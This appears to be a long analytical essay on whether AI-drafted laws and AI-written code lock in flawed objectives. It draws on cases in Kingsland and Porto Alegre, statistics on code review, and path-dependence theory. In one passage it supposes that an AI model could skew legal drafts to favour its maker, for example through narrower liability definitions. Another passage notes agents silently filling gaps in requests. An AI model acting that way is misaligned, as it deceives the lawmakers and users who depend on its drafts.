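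The office exists to catch mistakes like those Stan describes, which are small but have large consequences. Nobody has identified a bill written entirely by AI that Congress has voted on, so for now the House case is evidence of strain on reviewers rather than of flawed statutes. The rules on AI use are also unclear to some of the people who must follow them. An aide who uses Claude to manage an office's communications budget told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that "there are weird things around where the rules are".

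### No misaligned objective so far

None of these cases shows an AI system with a misaligned objective steering a law toward something its users did not want. Kingsland's texts contained errors, copied standards, vague wording and fees nobody had asked for. The House drafts contain mistakes, and in Porto Alegre the sponsor got the rule he wanted.

This is weak evidence that such objectives are absent. In Kingsland, a reporter could compare complete transcripts with the adopted texts, so a crude attempt at steering would probably have come to light, but a slight bias would probably have gone unnoticed. Researchers needed hundreds of before-and-after pairs to detect one in the AI-edited posts described earlier, and nobody has made a comparison of that kind for AI-drafted laws. Kingsland stands out because it was the only one of more than 120 local governments to hand over a full history, and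 its use of AI may be quite ordinary.

### What each check can catch

A draft normally passes through legal review and a vote, and people can later challenge the law in court or amend it. Each step catches different problems.

Drafting lawyers are good at finding errors such as a reference to a zone that does not exist or a distance with no fixed starting point. They would not usually reject the hospital formula from the opening example, because defining waiting time is a policy choice and their job is to express the client's policy. Some drafts never reach them. Monique Priestley, a Vermont state representative, told McQue that a lobbyist's AI-written amendment could go straight to a committee chair and become law without any lawyer reading it, though she knew of no case of this happening. In small governments, the official who wrote the prompt may be the only reviewer. Mila Gascó-Hernández,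 who studies local governments' use of AI at the University at Albany, told Transformer that she sees public employees use AI output without "reading it, reviewing it, adapting it to their local context".

Voting brings in people who can ask what a law is for, but the Porto Alegre and Kingsland councils didn't know a chatbot had written the text they were voting on, and no member of either council voted against it. A public hearing can do more because it brings in people who know the subject. Kingsland's water superintendent recognized the mistaken fee when a reporter asked about it, so the city had the knowledge it needed to correct the draft, but nobody used it before the vote.

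Courts mostly review how a law was made and whether it breaks a higher law. The threat of a challenge can be enough to get a law withdrawn. In November 2025, commissioners in Jones County, also in Georgia, rescinded their data center ordinances because they had not publicized the change early enough, GPB (2025) reported. Georgia requires local governments to advertise a zoning hearing 15 to 45 days ahead. The report on Jones County mentions no AI, so officials can make Kingsland's procedural mistake without a chatbot. A federal agency must also show that it reached its decision by reasoning, so a rule would be vulnerable if its official explanation came from a model and nobody at the agency could defend it. But judges do not generally strike down a valid statute because it rewards the wrong behavior, so the hospital formula would probably survive in court.

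The remaining remedies, amendment and repeal, can remove a wrong objective as well as an error. Kingsland used them quickly. Eleven days after the vote on the data center ordinance, the businessman Kirk Tovey applied to rezone nearly 700 acres for an industrial park that could include data centers. Residents objected, and the commander of the nearby naval submarine base urged the city to wait. Gibbs (2026) quoted a local official who described an "overwhelming response from our constituents". Tovey had withdrawn the request by early May. Spell apologized for an "unintentional procedural oversight", according to News4Jax's *Kingsland to reconsider data center rules* (2026), and the city proposed to suspend the ordinance for 90 days. The Current (2026) reported that Spell was also recommending a moratorium on data centers. The council later rescinded the ordinance.

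This counts against the premises that people build on flawed texts and then leave them in place. But the conditions for repeal were unusually good. The ordinance had powerful and angry opponents, and when the city moved to suspend it, it was only two months old and no data center had been built under it. None of these conditions applied to the backflow fee. It was about a year old when the superintendent called it a mistake, and few people will organize over $25. Small errors of this kind could last for a long time, though a fee does little harm if it stays this small.

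### Arguments for and against drafting with AI

The security researcher Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders have argued that AI will let legislatures write more complex and detailed laws. Detailed laws have a democratic appeal because elected members settle questions that vague laws leave to agencies and courts. But they also have more definitions, thresholds and defaults that can contain a wrong objective and that reviewers have to check. Whether longer laws would be better therefore depends a good deal on whether review improves as fast as drafting.

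AI also helps legislators who have little or no staff. Vermont's legislators have no offices or paid staff, and Priestley uses language models to summarize bills and to see how other states handle a problem. One search found an existing law on personal information held by the state. She contacted a digital rights group about it and then decided to introduce a bill based on California's version. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told McQue that interns in their twenties already write a lot of legislation, and that AI may be better at it than some of them.

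Cary Coglianese, a legal scholar at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that language models cannot supply the policy judgment needed to make a law effective and fair, because they only predict a sensible next word. This reason is weak, since how a system was trained does not determine what it can do. His other point, that policy choices have to fit actual problems, is stronger. Even a very capable model would have had to check Kingsland's zoning code to know that the city has no heavy industrial zone.

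Calo worries that lawmakers who rely on models may repeat past practice when they meant to depart from it, because models learn from existing laws. Kingsland's ordinance fits this concern, although Spell himself chose the text to copy. The concern applies more strongly when the model supplies the wording without anyone choosing a text to copy.

Priestley raises the possibility that an AI company could shape its model's drafts to favor itself, especially in laws about AI. When she asked a model about the harms of AI, it gave her evidence that the technology is risky, which surprised her. Her test would reveal a model that praised its makers but would miss one that wrote slightly narrower definitions of liability.

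McQue found no regulations that limit the use of AI to write laws or require a person to draft them. The AI Governance Institute recommends that organizations disclose when AI has substantially drafted a document they formally adopt, and that a reviewer record at least one edit, comment or sign-off before approval. Kingsland's discrimination policy would have met the second recommendation, because somebody had changed the contact details. Coglianese suggests giving the same draft laws to trained people and to language models, asking both to find errors and inconsistencies, and comparing the results. If legislatures ran such trials on drafts with known flaws, they would learn which kinds of mistakes their reviewers miss.

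Public records law is another way to learn how officials used AI. West Covina, California, has sued one of its councilmen for his chatbot records, according to HeySoCal's *West Covina sues city councilman over AI use*. The city alleges that he admitted using AI for council work but failed or refused to hand over his prompts, and that state law requires him to release them. In Kingsland, the prompts and drafts let Hsieh trace the fee resolution to an offer that ChatGPT made and Spell accepted with one word. Residents would not have learned much from a label saying that AI helped with an ordinance.

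## AI-written code and whether people can still maintain it

AI appears to write a much larger share of new software than of new law, and several companies publish figures on the software share. Software teams keep a record of every change, including who reviewed it and whether anyone later undid it. Researchers can therefore test some claims on code that they can't yet test on statutes, such as the claim that reviewers still read what AI writes.

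People who worry about AI-written code may have different concerns. The code might contain more defects, it might work without anyone understanding it, or it might work but serve the wrong objective. The evidence for these three concerns differs considerably.

### What the percentages count

In May 2026, Anthropic's AI model Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the lines of code merged into the company's shared codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The company's leaders have also said 90 percent or more, but that estimate includes scripts and experimental code. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) reports that AI generated 75 percent of Google's new code as of April 2026, up from 50 percent the previous fall, and that engineers had to approve it.

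Such figures depend heavily on the unit. Suppose a team merges ten changes in a week. An AI agent writes two of them, at 900 lines each, and people write the other eight, at 25 lines each. AI has then written 90 percent of the lines but only 20 percent of the changes. If the people used AI autocomplete in four of their eight changes, AI has assisted with 60 percent of the changes. Some toolmakers instead report how often programmers accept a suggestion, which isn't a share of the code. Programmers may also rewrite a suggestion after accepting it.

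Published figures mix these units. TechSpot's *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code* reports that Microsoft's chief executive put AI's share of the code in some projects at 20 to 30 percent in April 2025. It also reports Meta's target for 55 percent of code changes in certain groups to be "agent-assisted" by the end of that year. In a survey by Sonar, which sells code-checking tools, 1,149 people who write code or manage those who do estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42 percent of their code in 2025. The 47 percent in the title of Cross (2026), *AI-Generated Code Hits 47% of All New Code*, comes from a survey by JetBrains, which also sells programming tools. EconoTimes notes that nobody has measured the share for the whole industry.

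Open-source software allows a more direct count because anyone can read its code. AI World's *AI agents are increasingly writing open source software code* (2026) covers a million repositories, the folders in which projects keep their code. A pull request is a proposed change that colleagues can review before merging it. AI agents were named co-authors of 2 percent of pull requests in October 2025 and 10 percent in May 2026. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found traces of AI in 17 percent of pull requests to AI projects at 224 organizations, which is a minimum because AI use often leaves no trace. Researchers estimated that programmers in the United States wrote about a third of new functions with AI support by the end of 2024, according to Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users*. AI use didn't fall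 between 2024 and 2026; the earlier study used software to detect any AI help, while AI World counted only agents listed as co-authors.

The share of code lines written by AI is also weak evidence of who made the decisions. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* points out that nobody knows how to convert such a share into time saved. Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that Anthropic gave this figure in September 2026, when Claude was writing most of the company's code. For an embedded objective, who decided what a program should reward matters more than who typed the code. Anthropic says people still supply the goal but "no longer need to supply the method".

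### More code, but not much more use

GitHub, the largest site for storing and sharing code, received about one billion commits, or saved changes, in 2025. By mid-2026 it was receiving 275 million a week, according to Anthropic. The argument about entrenchment depends on how much of this code other people come to rely on.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) uses data on more than 100,000 GitHub users to compare developers who took up AI tools with similar developers who did not. Autocomplete raised the number of commits by 40 percent. Interactive agents brought the cumulative rise to 140 percent, and autonomous agents to 180 percent. Releases, the versions that developers publish for users, rose much less. MIT Sloan reports a 30 percent increase. Quartz (2026) reports that the latest tools increased releases by 20 percent and lines of code by 741 percent. On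 four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately but total usage did not rise.

Demirer and colleagues blame human bottlenecks. They estimate an elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort of 0.25, so if AI effort becomes 10 percent cheaper relative to human effort, developers raise the ratio of AI to human effort by only about 2.5 percent. Making code cheaper to write therefore adds little when people still do the surrounding work at their old speed.

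These results weaken the third premise for now, since people don't build systems such as billing on apps that have no users. The results are less relevant to code added to programs people already rely on, such as a bank's payment software, because a new feature there has users from its first day.

### Whether other people can change the code

*Maintainability* is how effectively and efficiently people can modify a system to correct it, improve it or adapt it to new needs. This definition follows ISO 25010, an international standard for software quality, which lists "analyzability" as one component of maintainability. Analyzability is close to *comprehensibility*, or how easily a person can work out what the code does and why.

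Researchers measure comprehensibility by asking people to predict what a piece of code will do, find a fault in it or answer questions about it. The most direct measure of maintainability is how long someone who didn't write the code needs to change it. Software can also score the code's text. The commercial metric CodeHealth scores each file out of 10, with a lower score for any of more than 25 "code smells", patterns that make code harder to follow. The score doesn't measure whether anyone at the company knows what the file is for.

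*Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) directly tested whether AI-assisted code is harder for other people to extend, using 151 participants, nearly all professional developers. In the first phase, participants added a feature to a web application, some with an AI assistant and some without. Using AI cut the median completion time by 30.7 percent. In the second phase, new participants each received one of these solutions at random and had to extend it without AI. Those who inherited AI-assisted code did not differ significantly from the others in completion time or in the quality of the code they wrote.

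This is fairly good evidence that code does not become hard to maintain just because an AI assistant helped write it. But the experiment dates from late 2024, before agents that write whole changes by themselves were common. Each participant also inherited a single feature in one application, not years of accumulated changes. The lead author works for CodeScene, which makes the CodeHealth metric, but the team published its plan in advance and also measured completion time, which doesn't depend on that metric.

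### Review at a company that doubled its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their productivity within twelve months, measured in merged pull requests per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) draws on the company's records for 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average developer went from 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026. The company labelled about 90 percent of that April's pull requests AI-authored.

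The researchers attribute an increase of about 1.5 times to developers' own use of AI. The rest came in early 2026 for all developers at once, so the data can't show whether AI caused it. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, even though a target like this gives people a reason to split their work into smaller pieces.

Review did not keep up with the growth in pull requests. The company had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers. The table shows how the share of pull requests receiving each kind of review changed over the study.

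| Kind of review | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A review with a written human comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The share of changes that no person reviewed rose from 11 to 32 percent while the total number of changes tripled, so the number of unreviewed changes grew roughly ninefold. The median reviewer still wrote comments on about three reviews a month and approved about twice as many changes without comment.

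This was one company, with unlimited budgets for AI tools and a boss who wanted more pull requests, so the effect may be smaller elsewhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* found more mixed results across 224 organizations. People other than the author reviewed about 80 percent of the pull requests that showed no trace of AI, the same share as in early 2024. The rate for AI pull requests was typically 8 percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people produced it. Among "fleet operators", contributors with especially heavy automation, the rate was already only about 50 percent in early 2024, before they used agents, and it later fell below 30 percent.

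AI reviewers may make up for some of the lost human review. Anthropic tested its automated reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its website. The result is useful, but it comes from the company that sells the reviewer. An AI reviewer may also overlook another model's mistakes because of the shared errors described earlier.

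### Defects

He and colleagues found no sudden rise in defects as output grew and human review declined. The share of pull requests that reverted, or undid, an earlier change fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-authored change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix to the same repository than a new feature. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times and new features 2.1 times, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the fixes repaired old faults or new ones. They also warn that reversion rates miss many defects and any loss of maintainability.

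They also cite some less reassuring research. One study found that AI-generated code introduces technical debt, shortcuts that save time now but make later changes harder. Another found that developers rewrite code from AI agents more often than other code. He and several colleagues had found that open-source projects that adopted the AI editor Cursor sped up in the short term but grew more complex in the longer term.

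Much of this evidence may also soon be out of date. Many of Anthropic's staff thought Claude's code was worse than their colleagues' in late 2025 and about as good by May 2026, and the company expected it to be better within a year. These are a vendor's opinions of its own product, but models have clearly improved since most of the studies collected their data. A lasting rise in ordinary defects seems the least likely of the three problems, because people soon complain when a program crashes or gives a wrong total.

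### Code that nobody understands

There is better evidence that people understand less of what they build with AI. In a randomized trial, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 mostly junior programmers to complete short tasks with a Python library they didn't know. Half could use an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, the AI group averaged 50 percent and the others 67 percent, with the widest gap on questions about finding errors in code. The AI group finished slightly sooner, but the difference could have been due to chance.

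The trial was small and tested people right after they had encountered something new, so it can't show how well an experienced team knows its own system after a year. Participants who asked the assistant for explanations also did better than those who had it write everything. But the result fits other research, summarized by He and colleagues, that found AI assistance weakens developers' understanding of their code and their sense of ownership. One Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

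However, software that few people understand existed long before AI began writing code. Many government payment systems run on COBOL, a programming language for business records that dates from 1959. When unemployment claims soared in April 2020, New Jersey's governor, Phil Murphy, publicly appealed for volunteers who knew COBOL, because some of the state's systems were more than 40 years old.

Old software had already influenced the law by then. In March 2020 members of Congress wanted to replace a percentage of each unemployed worker's lost wages. Congress had full formal authority to do so, but many state systems could not have calculated individual amounts quickly, so it added a flat $600 a week to everyone's benefit instead. As a result, many low-paid workers received more than they had earned in their jobs. This is a mild form of what the argument predicts, but people wrote all the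 code, and the supplement expired after four months.

AI-written code could add a new problem if developers approve an agent's work without reading it, because there may never be anyone who understands the result. With COBOL, somebody once understood each program, and agencies lost that knowledge slowly as programmers retired and documentation went out of date. Skill can also decline across a whole organization, which would leave fewer people able to work out how the code works later.

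In other respects, AI could make code easier to maintain than it used to be. A model can explain a program whenever someone asks, and AI tools already help move old systems to newer languages. At Anthropic, Claude made more than 800 fixes in April 2026 that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The supervising engineer thought the work would have taken a person four years.

At the company that He and colleagues studied, adopting AI raised developers' output by 44 percent in repositories created since 2022. In older ones the gain was 12 percent, which the researchers couldn't distinguish from zero. The newer repositories also used more modern technology, so age may not fully explain the difference. In this data, which runs to April 2026, AI helped least with the kind of code that governments find hardest to replace.

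### Code that works but serves the wrong objective

Almost none of this research addresses the argument's central worry, because its measures can't detect a wrong objective. For example, a programmer or an AI agent might write a function that calculates waiting times under the hospital formula by counting the days from referral to first appointment. A test gives the function a patient referred on March 1 and seen on March 15, and passes because the function returns 14, as expected. The patient may wait until December for an operation, but no test covers this, because tests compare a program with its specification, which stops at the first appointment.

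More tests of the same kind wouldn't help, because if one model writes both the program and its tests from the same instructions, the tests will probably repeat its interpretation. Even a careful human reviewer mainly checks whether a change does what was requested. A review comment such as "why do we stop counting here?" is one of the few ordinary chances to catch the problem, so the fall in commented reviews matters more here than the steady reversion rate.

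Developers revert a change when they notice a problem soon enough to connect it to that change. The waiting-time function doesn't cause crashes, and the figures that managers watch improve every year. The patients the function harms have no access to the code and probably don't know it exists.

Reversion rates would reveal little about these changes even if developers caught some of them. If one change in 200 carried a wrong objective and developers eventually reverted a tenth of those, the reversion rate would rise by 0.05 percentage points. He and colleagues estimated that adopting AI lowered developers' reversion rates by 0.4 points, and they could barely distinguish even that from zero.

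Measures of user satisfaction have a similar weakness. Anthropic reports that Claude succeeded in 76 percent of its staff's most open-ended coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. A task counts as a success if another instance of Claude judges that the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. It still counts if the user asked for the wrong thing, and it may count if Claude filled a gap in the request and nobody noticed how. Open-ended tasks have more such gaps, so better scores on them will probably lead people to let the model decide how to fill more of them.

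None of this is evidence that AI-written code often serves wrong objectives. Nobody has counted such cases in code written by AI or by people, so it isn't known whether AI makes them more common.

The company's productivity target, which people wrote, is a small example of the problem. It rewarded merged pull requests, and their number doubled, but the count did not show that people were reading less of the code. He and his colleagues discovered this by examining review records, which were not part of the target.

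## Path dependence and why early choices are hard to leave

A flaw that reviewers miss does lasting damage only if people keep it after someone finds it. Economists have argued since the 1980s about how often this happens with technologies, and political scientists have extended the argument to laws and institutions. Almost everyone accepts that early choices influence later ones, but there is disagreement about whether people often stay with an arrangement that would be worth replacing. The argument about AI depends on the claim that people often do.

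### Increasing returns

Ordinary markets tend to correct themselves. If oil becomes expensive, people use less of it and look for more, and the price comes down. Under *increasing returns*, each new user makes a choice more attractive to the next one, so an early lead tends to grow. Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, lists four sources of increasing returns, taken from the economist W. Brian Arthur:

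- Set-up costs. Once a ministry has paid for a national billing system, connecting one more hospital is cheap, while any rival system would have to be built from nothing.
- Learning. Clerks get faster at using the system, and its suppliers improve it as they see it in use.
- Network effects, which Pierson calls coordination effects. A hospital gains from recording treatments in the same categories as its insurers and neighbors.
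- Expectations. People who expect a standard to win adopt it early, which helps it win.

David (1994), in *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?*, compares the codes and information channels an organization relies on to long-lived equipment. The appointment categories in the hospital formula are such a code, and they are valuable only while everyone keeps using them.

### Arthur's model

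Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, showed how chance can settle which of two technologies everyone ends up using. Puffert's *Path Dependence* gives a version with simple numbers. People arrive one at a time and choose technology A or B for good. For half of them, A is worth 10 and B is worth 8 when nobody else uses either. For the other half, the values are reversed. Each earlier user of a technology adds 0.1 to its value for the next person.

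Someone who prefers B will still choose A if A's extra users make up for the difference of 2. At 0.1 per user, that takes a lead of more than 20. Once A is 21 users ahead, every later user chooses A, so its lead keeps growing.

Until then, people follow their own tastes. If the two types arrive at random in equal proportions, each new adopter is equally likely to move A's lead up or down by one. One technology is certain to get 21 users ahead eventually and take over, but nobody can say in advance which one. On average, this takes 21 × 21, or 441, adopters. Small early leads matter a lot. If A gets 7 users ahead, its chance of winning rises from one in two to two in three.

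In the model, changing the outcome also takes a larger payment once A is far ahead. At the start, a payment of slightly more than 2 would persuade even people who prefer A to choose B. When A leads by 1,000, it would take a payment of more than 98 to persuade even the people who prefer B to choose it.

These results depend on there being many adopters. With only 100 adopters, the chance that either technology gets 21 ahead is about 7 percent. Arthur also notes in an earlier version of the paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), that both technologies can survive if the benefit of extra users levels off.

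In this version, the winner need not be worse than the loser, since each suits half the people. In Arthur's second version, the worse option wins. Everyone has the same tastes, and A is worth 10 at first and gains 0.1 per user, while B is worth 4 at first and gains 0.3. The first person chooses A, and so does everyone after that. A hundred people then get a total of 1,495 from A, although B would have given them 1,885. A waiting-time formula could beat a recovery-based one in the same way if the ministry already had good figures on waits and would need years to collect good figures on recovery.

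Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, object that somebody could profit by preventing this mistake. If a company owned B, it could pay the first 20 adopters a little over 63 in total to choose it. After that, people would choose B without being paid, and the company could recover its money by charging later users. They conclude that a market settles on the worse technology only under restrictive conditions, in which somebody knows that B is better but cannot profit from knowing it. This objection is strong for products with owners but much weaker for a funding formula, because nobody can patent a better one and charge the hospitals for it.

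### The QWERTY dispute

The QWERTY keyboard is the most famous alleged case of a bad choice that stuck. In the years before 1873, the inventor Christopher Sholes rearranged the keys of an early typewriter to stop its metal typebars from jamming. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, argues that the layout could easily have disappeared. The United States had only about 5,000 QWERTY machines at the start of the 1880s. Some rival machines had no typebars to jam, and their main row held ten letters that can spell more than 70 percent of English words.

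Touch typing arrived in the late 1880s, and teachers taught it on QWERTY machines. Offices then bought QWERTY machines because trained typists could use them, which gave new typists a reason to learn QWERTY. Retraining a typist was expensive but rearranging the keys on a new machine was cheap, so between 1895 and 1905 the main rival manufacturers began to offer QWERTY. David concluded that the industry had standardized on "the wrong system". He cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s, which found that the cost of retraining typists on the Dvorak layout was recovered within ten days of full-time work.

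Liebowitz and Margolis replied in 1990. According to Puffert, they showed that the evidence for a dramatic advantage came from dubious experiments, and they cited ergonomic studies that put Dvorak's advantage at 2 to 6 percent at most. But they did not address David's explanation that QWERTY won because independent schools and manuals taught touch typing for it first. David may well be right about why QWERTY won but wrong about how much worse it is than Dvorak. His article mentions an Apple computer with a switch that instantly converted the keyboard to Dvorak, and he doubted that many people would use it.

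Other evidence also favors the critics. *Separating Myth from Probability in the Origins and Evolution of QWERTY*, a 2011 paper, found that QWERTY was about as good a solution to a serious but temporary problem as its designers could have managed in 1873. Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) reports that in 2009 the economists Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan found no case of people staying with an inferior product in laboratory markets. They wrote that the danger lay "more in the minds of theorists" than in real markets. But a laboratory can't reproduce decades of training and equipment.

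Early leads can also vanish. Sony's Betamax had the American market for home video recorders almost to itself for nearly two years. Its rival VHS, which used a larger cassette with a longer recording time, was outselling Betamax within months of its American launch in 1977.

### Errors that people could fix

Liebowitz and Margolis separate three degrees of path dependence, because evidence for a weak claim often passes as evidence for a strong one.

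- First-degree: an early choice has lasting effects but does no harm. A country that drives on the left is in this position.
- Second-degree: the choice turns out badly, but nobody could have known that at the time, and changing it now would cost more than it would gain. People regret the choice, and they are right to keep it.
- Third-degree: a better arrangement is feasible and worth its full cost, or was at some earlier time, and people fail to adopt it.

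The full cost of switching includes the effort of getting everyone to agree. Suppose replacing a country's hospital formula would cost 4 billion dollars and give patients additional care worth 100 million dollars a year. At a 3 percent annual discount rate, that permanent gain is worth about 3.3 billion dollars today, so the ministry should keep the formula. If the gain were 300 million dollars a year, it would be worth 10 billion dollars today, and keeping the formula would be a third-degree error.

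Only a remediable error of this kind supports the argument about AI. A first-degree case contains no flaw. In a second-degree case, officials have good reason to keep the flaw, because replacing it would cost more than the harm it does from then on. A one-time switching cost can rarely justify accepting a very large harm that continues forever. The exception is a system so vital that removing it would be a disaster, as with electricity in Clarke's example. A flaw in such a system could do enormous harm even though people were right to keep the system.

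Puffert points out that the three degrees of path dependence also leave out how rewards are divided between winners and losers. A formula could pass the cost-benefit test for the country as a whole while seriously ill patients bore nearly all the harm. Pierson adds that unavoidable errors still matter for explaining why societies developed as they did. That is fair, but the claim that people will fail to correct AI's mistakes requires a case in which correcting them would be worthwhile.

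### Why politics may be worse than markets

Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) limit their skepticism about path dependence to private markets and say that "in nonmarket contexts less is known". Pierson, a political scientist, argues that politics is more prone to path dependence than markets are, for four reasons. People who want a new law need many others to act with them, and each would rather let the others do the work. Laws bind everyone, including those who dislike them, and people plan their lives and businesses around them. Groups that gain power can use it to rewrite the rules in their favor. And politics has no equivalent of prices or profits from which people can clearly see that a policy is failing.

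The usual corrections are also weaker in government. A badly run company loses customers to its competitors, but patients can't switch to another health ministry. Politicians think about the next election, and the costs of a reform usually come before its benefits. When an adviser raised the long-term finances of the US pension system in 1981, President Reagan's budget director, David Stockman, said he didn't want to spend political capital on "some other guy's problem" in 2010. Lawmakers also make their own work hard to undo, partly to protect it from opponents who may later win power.

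Pierson explains well why a bad rule might survive, but does not estimate how often bad rules do. Pierson acknowledges that governments, unlike markets, can order everyone to switch at once, as Britain did in adopting the metric system, but considers this a modest example because the cost was low and the main difficulty was getting people to move together. Pierson sees less reason to expect governments to order a switch when it is expensive.

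*Uses and Abuses of the Concept of Path Dependence* (Rixen and Viola, 2009) summarizes a different objection from the political scientist Kathleen Thelen. She argues that the keyboard model is too rigid for politics because institutions keep changing gradually after the first choice. Reformers who can't repeal a rule may add another on top of it, which political scientists call layering, or use an old institution for a new purpose. A health ministry could keep its waiting-time bonus and add a second bonus for patients' recovery. Repeated additions like this could remove most of the harm from a flawed rule without anyone voting to repeal it.

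### Inertia and vested interests

A bad rule can also last for reasons other than increasing returns, such as inertia. A factory may keep an outdated machine because it has already paid for it, but only until the machine wears out. Railway gauge, the distance between the rails, has lasted much longer. The standard gauge comes from horse-drawn coal carts near Newcastle, and more than half of the world's railway routes now use it, although most engineers have preferred something wider. None of the original track or rolling stock is still in use, but the gauge survived because new wheels had to fit the existing track and new track had to fit the existing wheels.

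Kingsland's mistaken backflow fee seems to have persisted through inertia. No one has reported that anything else depends on it, and the council could correct it with one vote. A regular review would catch such cases, but reviewing the railway gauge would only confirm that changing it is expensive.

A rule may also survive because it benefits someone powerful enough to protect it. Rixen and Viola would not call this path dependence, and they criticize Pierson for including it. They require an arrangement to strengthen itself from within, so outside support does not count. They think the broader usage leads researchers to diagnose path dependence too often. If the ministry would drop the hospital formula once the billing firms stopped lobbying, the obstacle is the firms' influence, and a change of government might be enough to remove it.

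The line is hard to draw in practice, because a formula can create the firms that later defend it. Page (2006), in *Path Dependence*, also disputes the idea that increasing returns are always the reason early choices are hard to leave. During the Second World War, wage controls stopped American employers from raising pay but not from offering health insurance. Workers came to expect insurance from their employers, and the health system grew to serve companies rather than individuals. Page argues that the wage controls were an important cause of this, along with the benefits of doing what other employers did.

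Page also points out that history can determine what happens in a given year without determining where things end up. The gold rush affected which parts of the American West were settled first, but settlers would probably have reached California without it. Likewise, a flawed formula might delay a better one by twenty years but have no effect after that.

### What an AI-drafted rule would need

Taken together, these distinctions set a high standard. An AI-drafted rule or protocol would meet the strong definition of path dependence if all of the following were true:

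1. People could have adopted a better version at the start, and it would have become just as hard to remove.
2. Each new user or dependent system makes leaving more expensive compared with staying.
3. Someone knows of a feasible alternative whose benefits exceed the full cost of switching.
4. People still don't switch, and the main reason is their dependence on the rule rather than neglect or a powerful beneficiary.

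Widespread use of the same AI model does not satisfy these conditions by itself. If fifty ministries get the same definition of waiting time from a model, they may all adopt it, but only because they used the same model. Any of them could drop it without affecting the rest. Leaving becomes harder if software companies start to build products for the shared definition, since a ministry that left would then have to pay for its own software.

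The hospital formula in the opening example clearly meets the first two conditions. Whether it meets the third depends on figures like those above. To find out, researchers would have to estimate how much harm the formula does.

The fourth condition is the most doubtful. No typist could change the keyboard standard alone, but the ministry sets the formula for every hospital and can announce a date for changing it. Its main obstacle is the one Pierson describes: the present minister would bear the burden of a reform whose benefits arrive under a successor. The ministry may not need to replace the formula. Measuring waits until treatment instead of until the first appointment would change what the bonus rewards and could leave most of the billing categories and insurers' contracts alone.

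A technical protocol drafted with AI could fit the strong definition better. Thousands of separate companies might have to change it together, and perhaps nobody would have the authority to make them, as with IPv4, the internet's older addressing standard.

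## How long institutions last and what ends them

The fifth premise is that people leave a flaw in place for so long that it counts as permanent. Few institutions have lasted nearly that long. Researchers have measured how long constitutions, government agencies and companies survive, and most end within a few decades. These lifespans are only a rough guide to how long an AI-drafted rule will last, because a rule can outlive the institution that adopted it, and people can drop a rule but keep the institution.

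### Constitutions, agencies and companies

Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007), in *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, tried to record every national constitution between 1789 and 2006. They found 792, of which 192 were still in force. They counted a constitution as ended when a country suspended it or replaced it without following its amendment procedure. They estimated that half of constitutions end by age 18, and that 19 percent last to age 50. The Cline Center's summary of their later book, *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, gives a median lifespan of 19 years.

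The average lifespan of constitutions varies by region, from about 10 years in Africa and 12 in Latin America to 32 in Western Europe. The legal scholar Brian Christopher Jones counted 95 constitutions in Western Europe and North America and found that they had lasted 43 years on average.

Ease of amendment was one of the strongest predictors of how long a constitution lasted. Elkins and colleagues estimated that a constitution that was easy to amend had a 70 percent chance of reaching age 50, compared with 13 percent for one that was hard to amend. Constitutions also lasted longer if courts could review whether laws complied with them, since judges can adapt an old text by reinterpreting it. A constitution's long life is therefore often a sign that people have been able to correct it, and is weak evidence of whether its mistakes have lasted.

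Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, followed all 426 US government agencies that he could identify as created since 1946. By the end of 1997, 251 of them, or 59 percent, were gone. That is about 3.9 percent a year, close to the rate for constitutions. Agencies' reputation for permanence rests partly on a 1976 study by Herbert Kaufman, who found that only 27 of 421 had ended. But he looked at agencies that existed in 1923 or 1973, so he missed any that Congress or a president had created and abolished in between.

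However, Lewis also counted an agency as terminated if it lost its name, place and some of its functions, even if other functions continued elsewhere. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, it created the Surface Transportation Board to do the remaining work. The government rarely gives up a function altogether, so Lewis's figures overstate how often functions end. Agencies created by statute were about half as likely to end as those created by executive action, which suggests that a flaw written into law would be harder to remove than one in an executive order.

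Companies disappear faster still. Madeleine Daepp and colleagues reported in 2015 that about half of publicly traded North American companies disappear within roughly a decade, whatever their age. Many disappear because another company buys them, and the buyer may keep their software and contracts.

### What these rates imply

If an institution's risk of ending is the same every year, a median life of 19 years means an annual risk of about 3.6 percent. The chance of lasting a century is one half raised to the power 100/19, or 2.6 percent. An even chance of lasting 1,000 years would require an annual risk of about 0.07 percent, about fifty times lower.

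The risk may also fall with age, as people get used to an institution and build on it. The last column below assumes that it falls steeply, so that an institution has an even chance of surviving for a further period equal to its current age plus 19 years. A 50-year-old institution, for example, would have an even chance of lasting another 69 years.

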